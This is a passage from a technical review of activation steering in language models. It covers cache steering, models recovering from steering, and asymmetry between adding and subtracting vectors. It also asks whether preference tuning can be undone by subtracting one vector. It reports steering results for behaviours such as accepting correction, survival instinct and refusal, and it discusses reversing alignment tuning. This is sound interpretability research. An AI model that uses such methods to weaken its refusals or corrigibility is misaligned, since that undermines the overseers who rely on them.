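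I would not expect cancellation to work for every edit, because two other methods deliberately rely on the cache. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) try to make small models reason step by step by adding vectors directly to the stored keys and values of one token, once, after the model has read the prompt. This raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 68.5% to 67.2% on school maths problems. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors that they add to a few prompt tokens and never during generation. They attribute the effect mainly to the altered cache, and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it could persist through contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

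These edits either target every layer of the cache or are trained for this use, whereas the cached traces in Vitenko's experiment are a by-product of edits at a few scattered tokens. Steering every token may differ from both. Vitenko cites earlier work in which such edits built up in the cache until the output became incoherent after a few turns of conversation. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a case study on verb tense, likewise found that late or prolonged steering could make the text change topic or become incoherent.

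If an edit adds a vector directly to a cache entry, subtracting that vector restores the entry exactly, even hundreds of tokens later, because later layers never process a stored entry again. But the tokens generated in the meantime may still reflect the edit, both in their wording and in their own cache entries. The only certain way to return to the unedited state is to delete everything the model wrote under steering and run the original prompt again.

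### Recovery while steering continues

A model sometimes returns to its earlier behaviour while the edit is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding a direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token. They took the directions from sparse autoencoders and set the strength of each so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the answer contained an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right".

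Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt scored higher than the first. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. In one case, the model was asked to explain probability while the edit pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", then gave a reasonable explanation that scored 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. This is partial restoration without cancellation, because the vector is present in every token up to the end.

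Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so they don't ordinarily do this. Steering with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a restart rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 autoencoder features whose activity differs between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of about 4.2%.

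Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart need not mean that the model has detected tampering inside its activations. In another control, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and let the model continue with steering switched off. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% on the same prompts under steering. About 95% of the restarts without steering led to a better answer, compared with roughly half under steering. The active edit therefore makes both the restart and the recovery less likely.

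The same control also directly tests switching an edit off while keeping the text generated under it. Even with no steering and a fresh cache, the model explicitly corrected itself in at most about one case in seven. Some of the other answers may have returned to the question without an explicit correction, which the scoring would have missed.

The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain, because the correction puts on-topic text into the context, which should by itself help the model stay on topic. To measure how much, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length, written without steering. On a separate relevance scale, the continuations scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without an opening and 54.5 for text that followed the model's own corrections.

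They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the edit. Selection may also contribute if the 447 episodes in this comparison are ones where the second attempt improved, as in the headline rate, because the natural corrections would then have been selected for improvement and the new continuations would not.

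The restart rate is also easy to change. In the largest model, it rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when the prompt told the model to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself drifting. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

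## Does subtracting a direction do the opposite of adding it?

The opposite effect, unlike cancellation, concerns an unedited activation. Adding v and subtracting v move that activation the same distance in opposite directions, but the text need not change in opposite ways. In some experiments, adding and subtracting the vector both work well, while in others both shift the behaviour in the same direction.

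### Slope and curvature

Let s(a) be a score for the behaviour at steering strength a, such as how strongly the model favours a casual answer over a formal one. For small a, a smooth score follows the second-order Taylor expansion

s(a) ≈ s(0) + a (g·v) + ½ a² (vᵀHv)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each entry of the activation. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change as the activation moves. So g·v is the slope of the score along v, and vᵀHv is its curvature. Swapping a for −a reverses the slope term but leaves the curvature term alone, because a² stays the same:

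effect of adding: a (g·v) + ½ a² (vᵀHv)

effect of subtracting: −a (g·v) + ½ a² (vᵀHv)

The two effects sum to a² (vᵀHv). This sum is zero if subtracting the direction does exactly the opposite of adding it, and otherwise it measures the asymmetry. At strengths too large for the expansion, one can still compute the sum directly from measurements of s(a), s(−a) and s(0).

Suppose the slope is 2 and the curvature is 1. At strength a = 1, adding the vector raises the score by 2.5 and subtracting it lowers the score by 1.5. At a = 4, adding it raises the score by 16 and subtracting it leaves the score unchanged. Above a = 4, subtracting it raises the score too. The slope term grows in proportion to the strength, and the curvature term grows with the square of the strength, so adding and subtracting are most likely to have opposite effects at low strengths.

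Useful strengths are often too high for the effect to stay linear. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as pirate talk and neuroticism, at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the intended trait grew stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Incoherent text expresses neither a trait nor its opposite, so this damage probably lowers the trait score whether the direction is added or subtracted, and appears as curvature when the score is plotted against strength. Bas and Novak tested only positive strengths, but they cite earlier work which found that models are often easier to steer one way than the other along the same dimension.

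### Equal shifts that look unequal

Some asymmetry comes from the scale on which researchers measure the behaviour. Before a model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for each candidate, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token against the other. If the model gives the casual answer with probability 0.90 and the formal one with probability 0.10, the log-odds are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. If adding v raises the log-odds by 2 and subtracting it lowers them by 2, the probability of the casual answer rises to 0.985 with addition and falls to 0.549 with subtraction.

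Adding and subtracting the vector change the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts, so the two shifts sum to zero. But from a starting probability of 0.90, adding it raises the probability by 8.5 points and subtracting it lowers the probability by 35.1, for a sum of −26.6 points. The changes differ in size here because there is less room above 0.90 than below it, not because the vector is lopsided. From a starting probability of 0.50, the same shifts give 0.88 and 0.12, which are equally far from the start.

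An asymmetry in probability is therefore good evidence about the model only if it remains after converting to log-odds. Scores that another language model assigns to whole texts can't be converted this way, but one can still check whether they lie near an end of the scale. The average formality scores for Kialy and colleagues' lopsided tone vector stayed away from both ends, so a floor or ceiling probably doesn't explain the asymmetry.

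### The same vector with both signs

Im and Li added and subtracted a difference-of-means vector on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last column gives the change in that probability when they added the vector, only for questions where the unsteered model already favoured that answer.

| Behaviour | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Change where the model already showed the behaviour |
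|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69% | 14% | −9 points |
| Accepting correction | 86% | 24% | −44 points |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's puzzle | 65% | 32% | −7 points |
| Refusal | 88% | 23% | −34 points |
| Claiming self-awareness | 65% | 14% | −21 points |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 22% | −53 points |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 28% | −24 points |

The sign matters for every behaviour. Whether the effects are equal and opposite depends partly on the unsteered model's average. If that average was 58% for accepting correction, the two shifts would be about equal in log-odds, but if it was 75%, the downward shift would be three times the upward one. Im and Li also chose the best strength for each sign separately, between 0.5 and 3 times the vector, so the two edits may differ in size.

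The last column is more surprising, because adding a vector for a behaviour made that behaviour less likely wherever the model already showed it. Im and Li attribute this to how they built the vector, which is the average change in activations from examples without the behaviour to examples with it. That method doesn't account for activations that already reflect the behaviour.

Suppose formal activations are at −1 along the tone direction, casual ones are at 1, and the vector has length 2. Adding the vector moves a formal activation to 1, where casual ones normally are, but moves a casual activation to 3. Subtracting it moves a casual activation to −1 and a formal one to −3. Adding the vector to formal activations and subtracting it from casual ones therefore have opposite effects. Adding it to and subtracting it from the same activation is a different test, because at least one of the results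 falls outside the range the examples covered.

The ceiling explains part of the loss but not all of it. If every question started at a probability of 90%, a vector that raised the log-odds by 2 on half the questions and lowered them by 2 on the other half would lower the average to 77% without favouring either direction. But if the two answers' probabilities sum to 100% and every question starts above 50%, evenly balanced shifts of any size can't bring the average below 50%. They could lower the average by at most 50 points, and the loss for survival instinct was 53.

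A shorter vector would have less of a problem with overshooting. The vector that Im and Li took from a trained classifier points in a similar direction but is much shorter, at least in the case they plotted. It raised the probability by 1 to 12 points on the same kind of question for all seven behaviours, although it did worse overall.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Reversed effects also occur on measures without a ceiling, such as the difference between the logits of the two answers. Braun and colleagues used this measure and found that adding a vector had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, mostly at a strength of 1.

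Such a reversal could have two causes, and subtracting the vector on the same question would distinguish them. If the slope along v is negative for that question, subtraction will produce the intended behaviour. If the slope is positive but a large negative curvature outweighs it, subtraction will reduce that behaviour even more than addition did. Results from addition alone can't show which cause is more common.

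Braun and colleagues found two signs of a reliable vector. The first is agreement among the examples, meaning that the activation differences between paired answers point in roughly the same direction as their average. The second is separation. When they projected the activations onto the line between the two averages, the activations formed two tight, distinct clusters for reliable behaviours but overlapped for unreliable ones. Vectors with greater agreement or separation tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals.

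Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

which compares the distance between the two averages with the spread around them. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. To see why it works, they generated artificial activations from overlapping features, one of which was the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio was closely related to how well the difference of means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91), and almost unrelated to the maximum overlap between features. This is correlational evidence, as they acknowledge.

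Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope of the best straight line through the logit difference at various strengths, so it doesn't measure whether adding and subtracting a direction have equal and opposite effects. If the strengths are symmetric around zero, a pure curvature term doesn't change the slope. A behaviour can therefore have high steerability even if one sign changes the logit difference much more than the other.

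Bas and Novak found no such relation. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. But they didn't divide the separation by the spread, and they measured success as the average level of the trait in free text instead of the change steering caused. Both results may be right, in which case separation predicts shifts between two fixed answers better than it predicts the quality of a steered essay.

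In a longer treatment of the same experiments, Braun attributes unreliable steering to using a single straight direction for behaviours that the model often represents nonlinearly. A vector may therefore be right in one region of activation space and wrong in another. This is closely connected to curvature, because a slope that differs between two activations must change somewhere between them.

### Steering along sharp directions

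Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They took −log p, where p is the probability of a first token that signals the intended behaviour (such as "Great" for positive sentiment), and estimated its Hessian with respect to the steering vector. The directions with the largest curvature are "sharp" and those with the smallest are "flat". In the models they tested, the largest estimated curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

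Their formula for the Hessian has two parts, here at strength 1 and before averaging over prompts:

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − p pᵀ) J + Σⱼ cⱼ Hⱼ

In this formula, p is the list of all token probabilities, and J is the table of how fast each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Hⱼ is the Hessian of the logit for token j, and cⱼ is a weight that depends on the probabilities. If every logit responded linearly to the vector, all the Hⱼ would be zero, but the part with J would remain. That part comes from converting logits to probabilities, so it is the same scale artefact described earlier.

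Azizi and colleagues write that the part with J typically dominates. A sharp direction is therefore mainly one that the logits are very sensitive to, and the log-odds along it need not be lopsided. They also measured the curvature with the steering vector already added, but comparing addition with subtraction requires the curvature at the unedited activation.

To test the sharp directions, they kept only the part of each difference-of-means vector along the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled it and added it at ten strengths. They tested 36 combinations, covering three models of seven or eight billion parameters, four behaviours and three layers per model. In every combination, the unwanted token ended up more likely than the intended one at least 53% of the time, and in some as much as 100%.

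For comparison, random directions also gave rates of 60–86% in most cases. Only 17 of the 36 sharp results are above 86%, though some are well above it, including all three layers for refusal in Llama (100%). The rates for random directions may be high partly because the definition of a reversal, as written, compares the two tokens after steering without subtracting the difference between them before steering. If the unwanted token was already ahead on a prompt, that prompt counts as a reversal unless steering puts the other token ahead.

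A control experiment in the same paper is better evidence on whether subtraction does the opposite of addition. In several cases, adding the ordinary vector, which was built to strengthen refusal of harmful requests, weakened it. If the effects are opposite, subtracting the vector in those cases should strengthen refusal. The expected rates in the table assume an equal and opposite shift in log-odds, so they account for the 100% limit on refusal rates.

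| Model and layer | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Expected if opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | 89% |

Adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the refusal rate. With 50 prompts per test, the drop from 78% to 68% is five answers and could be chance, but the drop from 62% to 38% is less likely to be. The edits were strong (a = 5), and some of the missing refusals may be garbled text that the scoring didn't recognise. On questions that invite the model to agree with a misconception, the ordinary vector also pointed the wrong way, and reversing its sign made the answers even worse in 6 of 10 cases.

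Much of the trouble comes from the sharp component, which holds only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. High curvature can still give it a large effect. For example, if 3% of the squared length lies along a direction with curvature 100 and the rest along directions with curvature 1, the small part contributes 3 and the large part 0.97. Azizi and colleagues removed only the sharp component. The new vector was almost parallel to the old one, yet it gave better free-text results in all 25 cases they tested and raised Qwen's refusal rate at layer 10 to 98%. Some vectors that fail both when added and when subtracted may therefore contain a usable direction and a small disruptive component.

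### Suppressing and inducing

Subtracting a direction can also fail to do the opposite of adding it when the behaviour has no single opposite, as with the edited fact about the Eiffel Tower. A direction can remove an answer if it includes the features that support that answer, or if it disrupts the computation enough that the model gives a different one, but it can produce a chosen answer only if it includes features that represent that answer.

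Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a large test of this difference in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. An attribution graph shows which features influence a model's output on a given prompt. They built these graphs for Gemma-2-2B on questions with an intermediate step, such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and grouped the features by what they stand for. They then tried to swap one answer for another by suppressing the features of one entity (say Indiana and Indianapolis) while amplifying those of another (Minnesota and Saint Paul).

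For comparison, they made the same kind of edit with two other sets of features. One was a random set, matched in number and layer but taken from outside the relevant groups. The other was the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of what they represented. The table gives the share of pairs in which the new answer appeared.

| Question | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
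|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random edits almost never produced the new answer, but in three of the four sets of questions they suppressed the old answer more than the labelled edits did. They lowered the logits of both answers without changing which was higher in 35–39% of pairs in three sets and 19% in the fourth. Because the random edits also amplified features, these results show that disturbance in general suppresses an answer, not that subtraction alone does.

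Stronger amplification didn't produce the intended answer where an edit had only suppressed the original one. When Birardi and Paulo raised the amplification from 20 to between 50 and 200 on 80 near misses, they got no new successes. Replacing other company founders with Facebook's worked only with the full set of 67 features, not with just the one, three, five or ten most influential. In another case, they suppressed Microsoft cleanly, but the Oculus features they amplified represented the product, and the model leaned towards "Rift" instead of the founder's name.

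Suppression isn't always easy either. After an edit suppressed 88 features of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and amplified 195 features of *Guernica*, Vermeer's first name, "Johannes", still reached a probability of about 50% at the third generated token. The remaining features were apparently enough for the model to recover his name.

Incomplete coverage may also explain a result on reasoning models. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a sparse autoencoder feature for checking a conclusion by a different method. Adding the feature's direction for 512 tokens made an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model show this behaviour more clearly in 76% of competition maths responses and 93% of science responses, as judged by a majority of three language models.

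They then subtracted the same direction at every token while the model solved problems from a 2024 maths competition. The model still checked its work, but on average 9 times per response instead of 13. Responses shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. That drop is equivalent to one problem in a 30-problem competition, so it is weak evidence about whether the lost checks were useful.

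The two experiments use different measures, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared, but there are reasons to expect subtraction to be weaker. Fang and colleagues selected the feature for its ability to induce checking, which doesn't show that it is the only feature involved. In a related experiment they kept three features for each reasoning strategy, because different ones may work in different contexts. Their autoencoder also uses only 50 of its 65,536 features for any one token, so most features are at zero most of the time. Adding a direction can turn a feature on at any token, but subtracting it can turn the feature off only where it was already on. At other tokens, subtraction moves the activation to a value it may never take naturally, and also disturbs any other features whose directions overlap with this one.

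### Training a vector to work both ways

The formula for difference-of-means vectors doesn't account for the effect of subtracting them. Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the vector by both adding and subtracting it. BiPO adapts the DPO loss but keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only the vector v. Im and Li describe the objective as raising the likelihood of one answer relative to another.

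Take a prompt with a casual and a formal answer. At each training step, the method draws a sign d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and adds d v to the activations. Let R(d) be the resulting shift in the log-odds of the casual answer against the formal one, compared with the unsteered model. The loss is

loss = −log σ(d β R(d))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a positive constant. When d = +1, the loss falls as the casual answer gains on the formal one. When d = −1, it falls as the formal answer gains on the casual one. Training therefore looks for a single vector that does both.

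The expansion into slope and curvature shows why this favours symmetry. Write R(+1) = S + C and R(−1) = −S + C, where S is the part that changes sign with the vector and C is the part that doesn't. The average loss over the two signs is

½ [−log σ(β(S + C)) − log σ(β(S − C))]

Because −log σ is convex, this average is smallest at C = 0 for any given S. For example, with β = 1 and S = 2, a symmetric vector (C = 0) has a loss of 0.13. If C is 2, adding the vector shifts the log-odds by 4 and subtracting it leaves them unchanged, so the loss rises to 0.36. Training therefore rewards a large slope and penalises asymmetry in log-odds, where the ceiling doesn't distort the comparison.

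The answer pairs also solve part of the problem with suppression. They define the opposite of a casual answer for the training procedure, so subtraction pushes the model toward a definite target instead of only away from casual text.

However, the loss constrains the vector only at the two strengths used in training, so the effects may still become lopsided at three times that strength. The loss is also an average over pairs, so individual prompts may still move the wrong way. Braun and colleagues expect their findings on unreliable steering to carry over to BiPO vectors, though they didn't test this. And because R compares two answers, it can improve while both become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the casual answer falls by 1 and that of the formal answer falls by 3, R rises by 2. Ordinary preference tuning doesn't train the reversed sign at all, so nothing in its training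 ensures that subtracting a vector will undo it.

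## Can preference tuning be undone by subtracting one vector?

A saved copy of the old weights is enough to undo preference tuning. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) propose saving a single vector instead. They argue that DPO mainly shifts a model's activations along one direction, and report that subtracting one vector from the tuned model's last activations nearly restores the base model, meaning the version from before DPO. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves but not what it believes. They support this with a derivation from the DPO loss and measurements on tuned models, but the vector in the derivation is not the one they measured.

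### From the loss to a direction

Each DPO example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. If π(y|x) is the probability of answer y after prompt x, the model's log-odds for the preferred answer are

G = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

Let G₀ be the same quantity in the frozen copy of the earlier model. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β(G − G₀))

This is the BiPO loss without the random sign, and training adjusts the model's weights instead of a steering vector. At the start of training, G equals G₀ and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising G by 10 lowers the loss to 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to G is −β σ(−β(G − G₀)), which shrinks in magnitude from −0.05 to −0.027 over the same range. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have less influence on training.

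Now suppose each answer is a single token. The model computes a token's logit as the inner product of its final state h, the last activation before the output, with an output vector e that belongs to the token. The token's log-probability is this logit minus a normalising term. That term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the difference:

G = h·e⁺ − h·e⁻ = h·v, where v = e⁺ − e⁻

The gradient of the loss with respect to h is then

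−β σ(−β(G − G₀)) v

so the loss falls fastest when h moves along v. For example, if the two output vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and h is (2, 1), then v is (1, −1) and G is 1. Moving h by 0.5v to (2.5, 0.5) raises G to 2. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO works like a steering vector, pushing the final state in roughly the same direction on every prompt.

For answers longer than one token, the identity holds exactly only where the two answers first differ, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer*. For example, "The party was great fun" and "The party was most enjoyable" are identical up to "was", so those tokens contribute nothing to G. The next token contributes h·v, with v = e(great) − e(most). After that, one state follows "great" and the other follows "most", so the normalising terms no longer cancel. The gradient of a later token's log-probability is its output vector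 minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors, which changes with the context.

The token pair also varies between examples. Another casual answer may open with "Hey" where the formal one opens with "Dear", and e(Hey) − e(Dear) need not resemble e(great) − e(most). Jafari and colleagues note that the identity alone therefore gives no common direction. Deriving one requires a further approximation, for which they rely on Raina and colleagues.

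Even if every pair has the same v, h may not move along it, because DPO changes h only indirectly, through the weights. Suppose the two entries of h are 10w₁ and w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights. To lower the loss, h should move in the direction of v, here (1, −1). But a gradient step raises w₁ by 10 units for every unit it lowers w₂, so h moves along (100, −1), about 44 degrees away from v. In a real network, updates from other prompts also move h.

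### The measured shift

Raina and colleagues also measured the shift by subtracting the base model's final state from the tuned model's on the same prompts and averaging the differences to get a vector v*. In their conclusion they write v* = e⁺ − e⁻, but their derivation doesn't establish that the two are equal. The difference e⁺ − e⁻ is between two output vectors, whereas v* is an average over prompts with many different token pairs, so it can't equal every pair's difference at once.

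The cosine between each prompt's shift and v* was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Raina and colleagues stacked the shifts into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the shifts lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In LLaMA-2-7B and a model listed as Mistral-1.3B, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. This concentration along one direction appeared in the upper layers, from about layer 22. Adding v* to the base model's states reproduced most of the tuned behaviour, and subtracting it from the tuned model's states at a strength of about 1 nearly restored the base behaviour.

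A shift whose cosine with v* is 0.94 still has a component at right angles to v* that is √(1 − 0.94²), or 34%, of the shift's length. The singular values are consistent with this. If the shifts have similar lengths and v* is their main direction, 88% of their squared length lies along v* and 12% lies elsewhere. The second singular value is at most a tenth of the first, so no other direction accounts for more than 0.88%, and the 12% must be spread over at least 14 directions. This leftover part differs from prompt to prompt, so it may well contain whatever DPO taught the model about when to behave in which way.

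A fixed vector at the final state can't do that. Adding v* to h adds v*·e to each token's logit, and for a given token this amount is the same in every context, apart from the rescaling that many models apply just before the output. If it is 2 for "Hey" and 0 for "Dear", the odds of "Hey" against "Dear" rise by a factor of 7.4 in both a message to a friend and a job application. Raina and colleagues allow the size of the shift to vary with the prompt, which would help, but subtracting v* at one strength cannot match that variation.

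Fine-tuning methods other than DPO can also produce a large shared shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow topic creates strong biases in a model's activations, which are visible even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the activation difference between the tuned model and its base to the activations produced text similar to the training data, which is good independent evidence that this difference can contain information about the training. However, mixing unrelated chat data into the training weakened the signal, which the researchers interpret in their summary as a sign of overfitting. The uniformity of the training data may therefore affect how close to parallel the shifts are as much as the training method does.

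### Why the subtraction nearly works

Suppose DPO shifts the final state by (5, 1.8) on one prompt and by (5, −1.8) on another. The mean shift is (5, 0), and each shift has a cosine of 0.94 with it. Subtracting the mean leaves shifts of (0, 1.8) and (0, −1.8), so each state is about a third as far from its base state as before. Subtracting the mean nearly restores the base states whenever the shifts are similar in length and nearly parallel, whatever caused them. The subtraction experiment therefore adds little to the main finding, which is the cosine measurement showing that the shifts are nearly parallel.

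The experiment also reveals little about the rest of the network. It subtracts v* from the final state, which only the output vectors follow, so it corrects the result after all the tuned layers have computed it and leaves every changed weight in place. The earlier layers could have changed along one direction or many, and the test would come out the same as long as their combined effect on the final state was nearly constant. Subtracting a vector at an early layer would be a harder test, because the later tuned layers would then have to process the corrected state.

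Raina and colleagues also claim that subtracting the vector has the opposite effect, but their test at strength 1 only returns the tuned model to the base model, which cancels the effect of tuning without reversing it. Suppose the base model's log-odds for a casual answer are 0 and DPO raises them to 2. Subtracting v* once from the tuned model brings them back to 0. The opposite effect would be −2, which requires subtracting v* twice from the tuned model or once from the base model.

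Adding and subtracting v* at the final state are guaranteed to have opposite effects on a single next token, because the log-odds between any two tokens are linear in h and so shift by equal and opposite amounts. This guarantee doesn't extend to a whole answer, because the first changed token alters the context for everything after it. BiPO is better suited to producing an opposite effect because it trains for one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for example, the training pairs contrast relationship-seeking answers with relationship-avoiding ones.

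Raina and colleagues cite two earlier sources on reversal, but the preprint numbers they give lead to different papers. The number for "Unlearning alignment: On the reversibility of preference-tuned LLMs", which they attribute to Pan and others (2025), belongs to *Layer by Layer* by Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024). That paper compares how Llama 2 represents more than 60 language tasks before and after instruction tuning and doesn't test reversal. A search for the cited title finds no match. The number for the other source, which they attribute to Zou and others, leads to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which is about running models on very long inputs. Until someone locates the cited papers, the evidence for reversal by subtraction is the experiment in *D-STEER* itself.

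### Many small changes with one sum

If DPO's effect at the end of the network is nearly one vector, a small part of the network might produce it. An earlier explanation of how DPO makes models less toxic focused on a few "toxic neurons" in the MLPs. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation score that depends on the input. The toxic neurons' vectors point towards toxic words, and on this explanation DPO works by lowering their scores.

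Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They trained four models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and tested them on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Then, in the untuned models, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average scores after DPO. If the explanation were complete, this would lower toxicity about as much as DPO did. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 1, as rated by a trained classifier.

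| Edit | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons set to their scores after DPO | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four neuron groups set to their scores after DPO | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| One toxicity vector subtracted at the final layer | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |

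The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with Gemma at the low end and GPT-2 at the high end. The rest comes from small changes almost everywhere. The neurons' vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to their earlier versions, but many activation scores shifted slightly. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity than before and the others contributed more. DPO's effect is the difference between these decreases and increases.

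Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its score was positive or negative before DPO. In the three larger models, each group holds between 20% and 30% of these neurons. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO scores produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Such a high figure is partly to be expected, because the groups together contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity and the test leaves out every neuron whose change increased it.

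An edit that uses no information from the tuned model gives stronger evidence that the effect is spread out. Yang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how closely their vectors line up with toxicity, then changed the scores of the top 55% by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, but slightly worsened a measure of language quality.

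All of this is consistent with a nearly constant shift at the final layer, because small changes scattered across the whole network can add up along a single direction. For example, a thousand neurons that each add 0.005 along one direction together add 5. Subtracting that total at the final layer cancels the shift but leaves the individual neurons as they were after tuning.

The last row of the table is a more direct test of how much one vector can do. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic text and subtracted its direction from the final-layer activations of the untuned models. This achieved 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in Gemma but only 50% in Mistral. They limited the strength of the subtraction to protect text quality, and the classifier's direction isn't the same as v*, so a better vector might do more. They also measured toxicity along only one direction,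 which can't show how many directions DPO used. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, most neurons lined up inconsistently, with some pointing towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another.

### Where in the network the change happens

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports that the effect of preference tuning is concentrated in the middle layers of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Chaudhury copied activations from the tuned model into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-odds of preferred answers on 80 pairs. In a regression that predicted the effect from the size of the activation differences, only layer 8 of 16 had a nonzero coefficient. Copying only the four main components of layer 9's activations produced nearly the whole effect.

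If this is right, the shift in *D-STEER* results from a change in much earlier layers, and subtracting it at the end leaves that change in place. But the evidence is weak. It comes from one pair of models, and it isn't a clean test of DPO, because Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers rather than on preferences. The coefficient for layer 8 is also negative (−0.18), which means that larger differences there went with smaller gains. And copying the whole state of the last layer should reproduce nearly all of the tuned model's preferences, because only the output vectors come after it, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect reported for late layers.

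Other findings are mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning made Llama 2's representations specific to the task at layers 10 to 15 of 32, and that they stayed that way in later layers. In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity grew towards the last layers, though they note that this may be partly because they took their toxicity direction from the final layer.

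### Reversal by further training

Further training can also change a tuned model's behaviour back, without a vector. *Language Models Resist Alignment* describes a general tendency, which it calls elasticity, for tuned models to drift back towards their pre-trained behaviour when they are fine-tuned further. If so, moving a model back towards that behaviour should be easier than moving it away.

In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) looked for such an asymmetry. Han fine-tuned three versions of one small Qwen model. The first answers in proportion to the question, the second adds context and extra help to avoid saying too little, and the third gives only the minimum. Han then trained the over-helpful version on answer pairs that favour minimal answers, and the minimal version on pairs that favour proportionate ones.

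When users asked for an answer that stays within the question, the over-helpful version's answers fell from about 40 Chinese characters to 13, and the minimal version's fell from 27 to 22, the same length as the proportionate version's. But when users asked for enough information without rambling, the minimal version's answers grew from 29 characters to 35, further from the proportionate version's 23. Han concludes that the over-helpful habit is easier to reverse.

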